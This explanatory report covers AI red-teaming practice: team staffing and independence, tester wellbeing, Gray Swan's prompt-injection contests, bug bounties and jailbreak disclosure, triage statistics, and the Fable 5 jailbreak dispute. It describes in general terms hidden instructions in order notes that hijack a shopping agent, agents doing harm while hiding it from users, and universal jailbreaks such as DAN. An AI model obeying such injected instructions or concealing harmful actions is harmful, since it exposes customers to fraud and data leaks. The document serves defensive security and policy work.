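A red team's budget has to include the time people spend checking the results of automated attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that its system made 674 attacks on one model in about three hours, whereas preparing such a test by hand takes weeks. The system labelled 232 findings critical, which would take one person nearly 39 hours to check at ten minutes each.

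### What companies disclose

A retailer that wants to compare its red team with those at other companies will find few reliable figures on team size or testing frequency. One likely reason is that companies often do this work confidentially, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which is based on interviews with 22 practitioners.

Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI chooses outside testers but give little help with deciding how many to hire. They say the process takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to do it at scale. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's release by moving people from other teams. It doesn't give the headcounts, and those staff built defences as well as testing them. The company is also creating a team to monitor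 the main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness.

The people Ren and colleagues interviewed reported red teams of 4 to 50, most with ten or fewer members. But the sample was small, was recruited partly through personal contacts, and included university researchers. It is also unclear what counts as a team. The study's table lists a red team of 50 for one person at a social media company, who said in the interview, "Our team has four members". The retailer can't tell from these figures whether four testers are enough. Its own calculation of combinations, hours and changes is a better guide.

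### Independence and access

A vulnerability found just before launch can delay the launch, so the people responsible for the product have a reason not to want it found. One tester told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another said that his team broke into the systems behind an AI weather service, that the defenders couldn't fix the flaw, and that angry managers ordered the team to stop attacking. These are individual accounts, and the managers might describe the events differently. Still, the retailer's testers should report to somebody who isn't responsible for the launch date, such as the head of security, and the product manager shouldn't be able to dismiss a finding without someone else's agreement.

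Hiring outsiders can also reduce conflicts of interest, as Ahmad and colleagues note, but it may create others. Outside testers often have their own research or business interests, and early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage. They may also learn a working attack before anyone has fixed the flaw. A testing firm that hopes for another contract may not be very independent.

How much testers should know about the system is less clear. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws that the training suggests, and become less creative. Yet the search program in Nasr and colleagues' study beat one defence more often when it had a description of the design. The retailer could give two of its testers the system prompt, tool code and logs, and start the other two with only what a customer or marketplace seller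 can see. If the pairs swap after two weeks, each can look for what the other missed.

Testers also need the right version of the system. Ahmad and colleagues explain that a model without safeguards shows what it is capable of, but not how the finished product will behave. For the retailer, attacking a test copy with the filter off would show whether the refund tool does any checks of its own, and repeating the attack with the filter on would show whether a customer could get the money. The interface matters too, because API access allows thousands of attempts, while the chat window is closer to what customers use.

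The retailer probably can't inspect its supplier's safeguards in this way, but some government testers can. Anthropic has promised to give designated US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff work alongside them.

### Reading harmful material

Red-teamers have to produce disturbing material as well as review it, whereas content moderators review what other people have made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes a cycle in which testers get a model to generate something harmful, record how harmful it is and start again, sometimes playing a role throughout the conversation. Some people interviewed for *AURA* (2024) felt worse about themselves as they got better at this. One found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts because someone else had written them.

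*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there was little empirical research on how this work affects testers. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, some of whom have had post-traumatic stress disorder long after leaving the job. Moderators may see far more disturbing material than the retailer's testers will, so the risk to people testing a shopping assistant could be much lower. But the testers will still read abuse and may have to play a customer in distress.

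Most of the companies in the study by Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support, and testers relied on each other or kept quiet. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Consent means little if refusing a task would harm a junior tester's career, so the retailer should let people switch to other work without giving a reason.

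Automation can reduce how much people have to read. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that companies should use it to protect testers' well-being and skills, not to replace their judgement. But somebody has to label harmful examples before a program can learn to recognise them, and one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described that labelling as mentally exhausting.

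A limit on exposure also affects the schedule. Suppose the retailer limits each tester to five hours a week on abusive replies. Those account for 20 of the 120 combinations, or 60 hours of work. Four testers can do 20 of those hours a week, so this part takes at least three weeks, even if the retailer hires more people for everything else.

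## Reports from outsiders: contests, bounties and disclosure

People other than the retailer's four testers will also find flaws in its assistant. Suppose a student in Lisbon asks for a refund on a lamp two months after the deadline, with an order note in Portuguese, and gets her money back. She tries the same thing with a toaster, and it works again. She could report the flaw to the retailer, post it online, sell it, or keep using it to get refunds. The retailer can encourage her to report it by making that easier and safer.

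Companies hear from outsiders in four main ways:

| Route | Who takes part | What earns a reward | What they may publish | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Anyone who registers | Successes on set tasks, often with extra for speed or number | Mostly statistics, and a few attacks | Flaws outside the set tasks |
| Private bounty | People the company accepts | Beating a challenge the company has set | Nothing without the company's consent | Attacks by people it rejected or who wouldn't sign |
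| Public bounty | Anyone who follows the rules | A repeatable flaw that does real harm | Often the details, after the repair | Unreliable attacks, and whatever the rules exclude |
| Unpaid channel | Anyone willing to work for nothing | Thanks or credit | Varies widely | Flaws that take weeks to find |

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests on its online platform, Arena. In March and April 2025 it held one against agents built on 22 models, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies as sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, made an agent break its rules. An automated judge gave quick verdicts, and contestants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes.

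The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success. The cost per distinct attack may be higher, because the prizes partly rewarded the number of successes, so contestants, like attacker models, had an incentive to repeat one trick that worked.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Arena contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. The researchers grouped nearly identical successful attacks. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company paying for each success would have paid for all 63, even though they were nearly the same attack.

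In some respects, the contest made attacks easier than they are in real life. Contestants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off their filters, because it wanted to test the models alone. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

In other respects it made attacks harder than they are in practice. An attacker couldn't build up an attack over several turns, and each attack ran only once per model, although the same text may fail on one run and work on the next. Some scenarios also got much more attention than others because contestants chose their own targets, and neither contest tested this retailer's refund tool.

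Contestants' best attacks mostly stay private. Gray Swan published the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, a model anyone can download. None of those attacks worked on the closed commercial models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the downloadable ones, and the British and American institutes received everything.

Gray Swan relaunched Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest yet, again on prompt injection. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are funding $300,000 in prizes, with new scenarios every week until 2 November. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection says the targets are production agents and calls the challenge the most realistic of its kind so far. Reflection is a sponsor, so some of this is advertising.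 Still, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says the models on the public Arena now have their guardrails on, which would remove one weakness of the earlier contest.

Fredrikson also told Kahn that fewer people can do this work than before. The best red-teamer on the original Arena was a lawyer in Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots, but setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical skill. Arena's online community grew to about 15,000 people and hasn't shrunk, though he says keeping it together took a lot of effort. The new site has beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to bring in more people. The shortage matters to sponsors too, because contestants can only find what they know how to look for.

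### Private bounties

In a private bounty, a company picks the participants, sets a challenge and pays whoever beats it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran on its filters of the same name, which are trained from a written set of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten prohibited questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one, but this early version of the filters also refused far too many harmless requests.

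In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of the classifiers to the public for a week. People spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000. All 183 participants in the earlier private bounty had failed, but that result didn't show whether other people would fail too. The two tests used different questions, so they aren't a clean comparison of invited and uninvited testers.

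In July 2026, OpenAI turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement. The jailbreak has to defeat a challenge that OpenAI sets in advance. OpenAI may make smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion, so someone with a partial jailbreak may prefer to keep working on it without reporting it.

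### OpenAI's security and safety programmes

OpenAI also has two public programmes. The security programme began in April 2023 and pays for reports of conventional vulnerabilities, such as a way for users to reach data they have no permission to see. The safety programme, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March 2026, pays for reports of harmful behaviour that may not count as a security vulnerability.

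| | Security programme | Safety programme | Biology programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public | Public | By application, with an NDA |
| Example | Taking over someone's ChatGPT account | Hidden text that makes a user's agent leak private data | A universal jailbreak on biological hazards |
| Highest reward | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 at launch | $50,000 |

The safety programme excludes jailbreaks in general. OpenAI won't pay for results such as rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take specific steps to fix them. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that the programme doesn't reward requests for general product improvements. This probably partly explains why jailbreaks are excluded, since asking OpenAI to make the model harder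 to jailbreak is such a request. Researchers must also use their own test accounts as the victims.

For attacks that hijack an agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The rule spares OpenAI's staff from chasing reports they can't confirm, but it also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. Suppose a seller's order note makes the retailer's assistant leak an address in one conversation out of five. Over 1,000 orders, that is about 200 leaks, but a researcher who tried the note ten times would have only a 3% chance of seeing five or more. Even an attack that works half the time would succeed fewer than five times in ten tries about 38% of the time. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many tries count.

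The retailer could instead ask for the number of attempts and successes, and set the reward by the expected loss. An attack that works one time in fifty is worth paying for if an attacker can repeat it at no cost.

OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, but only in its security programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that critical flaws in main products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and that exceptional ones remain eligible for up to $100,000. The bonuses reward well-documented reports, loyalty to the programme and work on newly launched features. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* cites OpenAI's own example, in which the reward for a one-click account takeover rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

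At those prices, a skilled researcher has a strong financial reason to look for account takeovers and a fairly weak one to look for prompt injections. Quinn reported the safety programme's $7,500 limit when it opened. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes. Someone who hijacks an agent and reaches another user's data might be able to argue for the higher rate.

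Higher rewards also attract bad reports. Clubic reports that the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable submissions, many written with AI. OpenAI pays 15% extra for a reproducible demonstration, though it doesn't present its changes as a response to this problem.

### Unpaid reports

Anthropic takes unpaid reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that hosts vulnerability reporting programmes. The terms are otherwise generous, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

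An unpaid channel suits people who have already found a flaw. The student in Lisbon wasn't looking for one and might be happy with a thank-you and permission to keep the lamp. But few people would spend three weeks searching without pay unless they could publish the result or needed it for their own research. A company that offers neither money nor publication will mostly receive reports of flaws that people found by accident.

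### The case that disclosure is broken

In their August 2026 essay, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that people who find dangerous jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release and compiled the leaderboard of jailbreak costs. Both have an interest in better terms for outside testers, but they also have direct experience of the existing arrangements.

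Many companies offer no reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a definite route for jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

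Where a reporting channel exists, it usually requires a broad NDA. Anthropic's private programme forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A researcher who signs may never be able to warn a government or say publicly that the flaw existed. But without signing, there is no safe way to report a jailbreak about biological weapons, since posting it online would give it to anyone who wanted to use it. The essay quotes a Hacker News user who worked in the area and still thought an NDA was "a lot to ask".

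The companies also decide how serious each report is, often by criteria they don't publish. They like to announce that a model has withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to decide that a jailbreak wasn't universal. Gleave says companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetable for repairs. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which researchers can at least cite when they dispute a rating.

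Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber reports more openly than biology reports because the US government had pressured it over Fable 5's cyber abilities, not because the risks differ. They may be right, but the two subjects do differ. Publishing a vulnerability lets software owners repair their systems, but there is no equivalent fix to protect people from a published biological recipe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies ignore reports for fear that a written record would help someone sue them later. They cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive, but those warnings don't show that it explains xAI's silence.

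### Google's objection, and the case for secrecy

Google says it leaves jailbreaks out because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found that users can mark a reply as unsafe but get no acknowledgement and have nowhere to explain how they produced the reply.

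Both sides are partly right about repair. Anthropic blocked the technique that Amazon had reported in only weeks, but the new classifier raised more false alarms and left the underlying weakness in the model. A proper reporting form would be useful either way, because even a company that needs years to solve the general problem would benefit from knowing which jailbreaks currently work.

The case for keeping a vulnerability secret until it is fixed is stronger. In its policy on publishing vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix, because this can protect users. It aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, and it agrees on a disclosure date with the researcher once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place. The policy covers conventional vulnerabilities and explicitly excludes jailbreaks.

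Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that kind of delay but object to permanent silence. They would let an NDA cover the full prompts and harmful outputs, which could still be dangerous after one company has fixed the flaw. The researcher could describe the work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies before then.

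The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns whether an outsider may say that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to act. A company could argue that even a general description helps attackers by showing them what kind of attack works. That risk is real for some techniques, but it is hard to see how disclosing the repair time would help attackers.

The paper also recommends that companies accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, and let an independent expert hear appeals. If managers overrule the expert, the company should count those cases in its published statistics.

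### Coordinated disclosure

The model for these proposals comes from conventional security. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports of vulnerabilities since 1988. In coordinated disclosure, a case goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher reports the flaw privately.
2. The coordinator works out whose products it affects and tells those companies.
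3. Everyone agrees to keep quiet for a limited period, known as an embargo, while the companies prepare repairs.
4. The coordinator publishes an advisory once the repairs are out, and the researcher can publish too.

Since the coordinator doesn't sell any of the affected products, no single company can suppress the report. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early-stage project that depends on AI companies choosing to take part. They would eventually like an independent body that also grades jailbreaks, checks who is submitting them and pays rewards from a fund the companies provide.

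The process fits some flaws in LLM applications better than others. If the retailer's refund tool fails to check who owns an order, developers can repair it and everybody can agree that the embargo is over. It is less clear when a jailbreak has been repaired, because a filter may stop the reported wording but miss a paraphrase. Setting the publication date in advance would prevent arguments about whether the company had repaired the flaw, but would sometimes mean publishing too early.

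### Legal protection

People who test AI systems without permission take a legal risk. Trying to produce harmful outputs usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and the developer could close the tester's account or sue. Promises not to pursue security researchers may not protect them, because many of these promises exclude jailbreaks.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose that developers open disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules in good faith. They also want shared infrastructure that passes a report to everyone the flaw might affect. The paper has 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy (Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*).

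The retailer could write a safe harbour in half a page. It would require testers to use their own accounts, stop as soon as they had shown that a flaw existed, keep no customer data and return any money. The student would have to give back the refund for the toaster, but she wouldn't have to worry about legal threats from the retailer. The safe harbour would cover only the retailer's own terms, however. Anyone testing its assistant is also using the supplier's model, and the supplier's terms may be stricter, so the retailer should ask the supplier for written permission before inviting testers.

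### When one jailbreak affects several companies

Some attacks work on many models. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their contest on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

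The company with the strongest model may therefore receive the reports that its competitors most need to see. It's unclear whether a researcher who has signed that company's NDA may pass the attack on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has an agreement for sharing such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use it heavily and publish how much they use it.

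Disclosure is also harder to time when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose four companies need 3, 10, 30 and 90 days to block it. If the researcher publishes when the fastest has finished, the slowest company's customers are exposed for 87 days. If everyone waits for the slowest, the researcher and the other three companies have to stay silent for 90 days. None of these fixes will reach people who run their own downloaded copy of an affected model.

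Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If 20 organisations know about a jailbreak and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. A coordinator might reasonably start with the companies that train the models, since they can do the most about the jailbreak, and tell the businesses that rent those models later.

The retailer is one of those businesses. Its own filter or refund limit might contain the damage while the supplier works on a fix, but only if the retailer knows about the problem. It should ask for a contract clause requiring the supplier to warn it about serious jailbreaks within a set number of days, even if the warning leaves out how the attack works.

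## Triage: confirming, grouping and ranking findings

On Monday morning the retailer has an email from the student in Lisbon, 244 replies that a search program flagged overnight, and a tester's note that the assistant has been rude again. Each is a finding, a single recorded failure, and dozens of findings may come from one flaw. Triage reduces them to a short list. Someone reproduces each finding, checks that it did harm, groups it with findings that have the same cause, ranks the groups, and assigns each group to a person who can act on it.

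The order is flexible. If a stranger reports that the assistant is giving out home addresses, the retailer should probably switch something off before counting how often it happens.

### How many tries a report deserves

A language model's replies vary from run to run, so the same order note can produce an undeserved refund on one attempt and a refusal five minutes later.

Let p be the chance that a flaw shows itself on one try. The chance that it stays hidden is then 1 − p for one try and (1 − p)^n for n independent tries, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

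1 − (1 − p)^n.

A flaw that appears in 5% of tries has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 tries. Testers who close a report whenever 20 tries show nothing will wrongly dismiss more than a third of such flaws. To have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw, a tester needs 59 tries.

| Success rate per try | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time by hand, at five minutes a try |
|---|---|---|
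| 50% | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 20% | 14 | 70 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | about 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | about 25 hours |

A program can make 299 tries for a few dollars at most, so reruns are worth automating as soon as somebody has the exact input. That input includes the customer's message, the order record, the help pages that the search retrieved, the earlier conversation and the model version. If the logs contain only the chat, the tester may be rerunning something different from the original attempt.

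The formula also assumes that the tester has recreated the conditions that trigger the flaw. If the late refunds happen only when a courier has recorded a delay, a tester using an order without a delay could try a thousand times without seeing one. After a few dozen failed attempts, it is often better to ask the reporter for details than to keep trying.

Logs also expire. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and that this policy causes it real problems with customers. A report that arrives in the sixth week after a jailbreak would be much harder to check.

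### Unreliable attacks that still pay

OpenAI's 50% rule for attacks that hijack an agent may be tolerable for deciding whom to pay, but a similar rule would be a poor way to choose what to repair. If the retailer tried an attack ten times, and the attack works 5% of the time, it would succeed five or more times in only about one of every 16,000 such tests. Under such a rule, the retailer would almost always discard it.

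Attackers can profit from attacks that fall well below a 50% success threshold. If a message costs c and works with probability p, one success costs c/p on average. At one cent a message and a 5% success rate, getting a $40 refund costs the attacker an average of 20 cents. The attacker breaks even at one success in 4,000 messages.

Failed attempts can also have consequences for the attacker. If each one carries a 10% risk that the retailer suspends the account, an attacker with a 5% success rate gets the refund before losing the account only about 34% of the time. A seller who puts an instruction in an order note takes less risk, because buyers make the attempts whenever they ask about their parcels. The person doing triage should therefore record who makes each attempt and what the attacker spends or risks on it, alongside the success rate.

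### Sixty-one hours of reading

The overnight search made 10,000 attempts, of which 50 succeeded, though nobody at the retailer knows that number. The judge catches 90% of the successes, which is 45. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199. At 15 minutes each, the 244 flags take 61 hours to review. The retailer's four testers have 100 productive hours a week between them, and they would spend about half of that time on false alarms.

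| Judge | Real successes flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% | 61 hours |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 2% | 49.5 | 199 | 20% | 62 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% | 24 hours |
| Catches 76.4%, wrongly flags 2.3% | 38 | 229 | 14% | 67 hours |

Because successes are so rare, the false-alarm rate determines nearly all of the workload. Improving the catch rate saves no time, but it finds four or five more successes, and one of those could be the only sign of a serious flaw.

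The last row uses the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured in 2026 for FAR.AI's leaderboard. They required three automated checks to agree, which reduces false alarms but misses some real successes. If each check caught 91% of successes and erred independently, all three would agree on only about 75%. Their checks were less reliable on some subjects than on others, as were the model judges that Microsoft described in 2025. A single reliability figure is therefore of limited use to a retailer whose outcomes range from refunds to scorched toaster cords.

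The retailer can measure its judge's false alarms by reviewing the flagged replies. Misses are harder to measure because they are hidden among the 9,756 replies that the judge passed. A random sample of 500 of those has only a 23% chance of including any of the five missed successes. A better method is to run the judge on a hundred replies that people have already confirmed as successes and count how many it catches. The measured catch rate will probably be too high, since the test covers only the kinds of success that somebody has already noticed.

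### From a bad reply to a harm

A reviewer who agrees with the judge still has to establish what happened. For example, the assistant may have told a customer that a refund was on its way when the payment log shows no payment. That failure should be grouped with wrong answers, not undeserved refunds. The model may have made up an address that appears in a reply. A tester may have tricked the assistant into revealing the returns policy, which is already on the website.

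Public claims need the same checks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5. Even a genuine screenshot of such a success doesn't show how often the method works, whether the answer was correct, or whether a search engine would have given the same answer.

Reviewers should also note whether the filter was on, since a refund from an unfiltered test copy may be out of a customer's reach.

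### When two findings are the same flaw

The reviewers have confirmed 45 findings. They could group them by wording, by technique or by cause.

Grouping findings by wording is the easiest to automate, since a program can compare texts and group near-duplicates. This works well when an attacker model has produced many rephrasings of one successful attack. But it separates Portuguese and English requests that exploit the same missing check, and it merges identical sentences that need different fixes because one came through the chat and the other through an order note.

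Grouping by technique puts attacks together if they use the same trick, such as asking the model to play a role. It suits researchers, because published techniques have names, but it can give a misleading count. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release, reports that the organisation's tests found 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. These are distinct combinations of some 60 known techniques, so many probably share parts. FAR.AI's technical report corrects for this overlap when it estimates costs. If all 448 were equally good and overlapped by 0.5 (an invented figure), the same correction would count them as about two.

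Grouping the retailer's findings by technique also puts together problems that need different fixes. One role-play may get a refund because the refund tool never checks the date, and another may get an insult. A date check would stop only the refund. Attacks that use flattery and attacks that use a forged receipt would go into separate groups, even if the same date check would stop both.

Developers need findings grouped by cause because they repair causes. But with no faulty line of code to point to, people can describe a cause too broadly or too narrowly. "The model follows instructions in documents" explains the umbrella recommendations, the leaked addresses and much else, but nobody at the retailer can repair it. A description that is too narrow applies to only one sentence.

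A practical compromise is to try a repair on the test copy and rerun all 45 findings. If a date check in the refund tool stops 31 of them, those 31 can share one entry, even if their wording differs. The repair has to be narrow, because a filter that blocked every message would stop all 45 and show nothing about their causes. Unreliable findings need enough reruns to tell a repair from chance, since an attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row with no repair.

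Some findings belong in more than one group. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot chained several weaknesses, and fixing any one of them could have stopped it. The retailer should list such a finding under each weakness, or a developer may fix one and leave the others open to later attacks.

### Ranking by loss

Four flaws account for the retailer's 45 findings. The figures below are invented, and in practice most would be guesses. For the leaked addresses, an attempt is an order that carries a seller's hidden instruction, and for the product advice, it is an honest question from a customer.

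| Flaw | Findings | Success per attempt | Attempts in a month | Cost of one success | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late refunds | 31 | 40% | 100 | $40 | $1,600 |
| Insults | 9 | 60% | 50 | $5 | $150 |
| Dangerous product advice | 3 | 1% | 2,000 | Possible injury | 20 bad answers |
| Leaked addresses | 2 | 2% | 1,000 | $500 | $10,000 |

The leaked addresses have the largest expected loss in dollars, but they rank last by number of findings, where refunds come first, and nearly last by success rate, where insults come first. The number of findings mostly reflects where the search program spent its time.

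The managers can't sensibly put a monetary value on a customer's injury, so they have to rank the dangerous advice by judgement. They would probably be right to rank it first.

The retailer can make these estimates because it knows its own business. A company that sells a general-purpose model has to estimate what strangers might do with it, and others may reach different estimates.

### The finding that took Fable 5 offline

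In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government argued over the vulnerabilities and exploit code that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic later confirmed the result, so the dispute was about its severity.

Officials learned of Amazon's report within days of the model's release on 9 June. They demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, according to *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article in Компьютерное Обозрение that relays Politico's reporting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that the flaws were limited and that no company could offer complete immunity.

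On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic replied publicly the same day that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases across the industry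 would essentially stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The administration gave less of its reasoning in public. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks of the model's more dangerous abilities were imminent. If so, officials worried less about these particular vulnerabilities than about what somebody might extract next. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 could return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

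Anthropic and the government then worked on the technical questions together. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after Anthropic retrained a filter, the government lifted the controls on both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that users regained access on 1 July.

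Anthropic published a fuller comparison on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could reproduce the demonstration.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers very little. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the technique might have got more out of Fable 5 on a target too hard for Haiku. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, and that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agree that Anthropic's safeguards are extraordinarily strong. Both statements come from the company whose product had been off the market. Resilient Cyber also says that CAISI verified the new filter's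 success rate, but Anthropic's post doesn't claim this.

Outside commentators mostly agreed with Anthropic about how severe the jailbreak was. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls it minor at most, but acknowledges very limited knowledge of the specifics. According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

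### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon and other partners. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do as well | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
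| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

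The scores add up to one of five provisional levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain concerns skill in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models. A jailbreak might help only novice attackers but be very easy to use, or it might help experts but require skilled prompting. Capability gain also depends on output quality. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred supposed vulnerabilities and only five are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those five.

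DAN, from the early days of ChatGPT, is an extreme example of a broad jailbreak. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, people could add it to almost any text to get answers on restricted subjects, from hacking to weapons.

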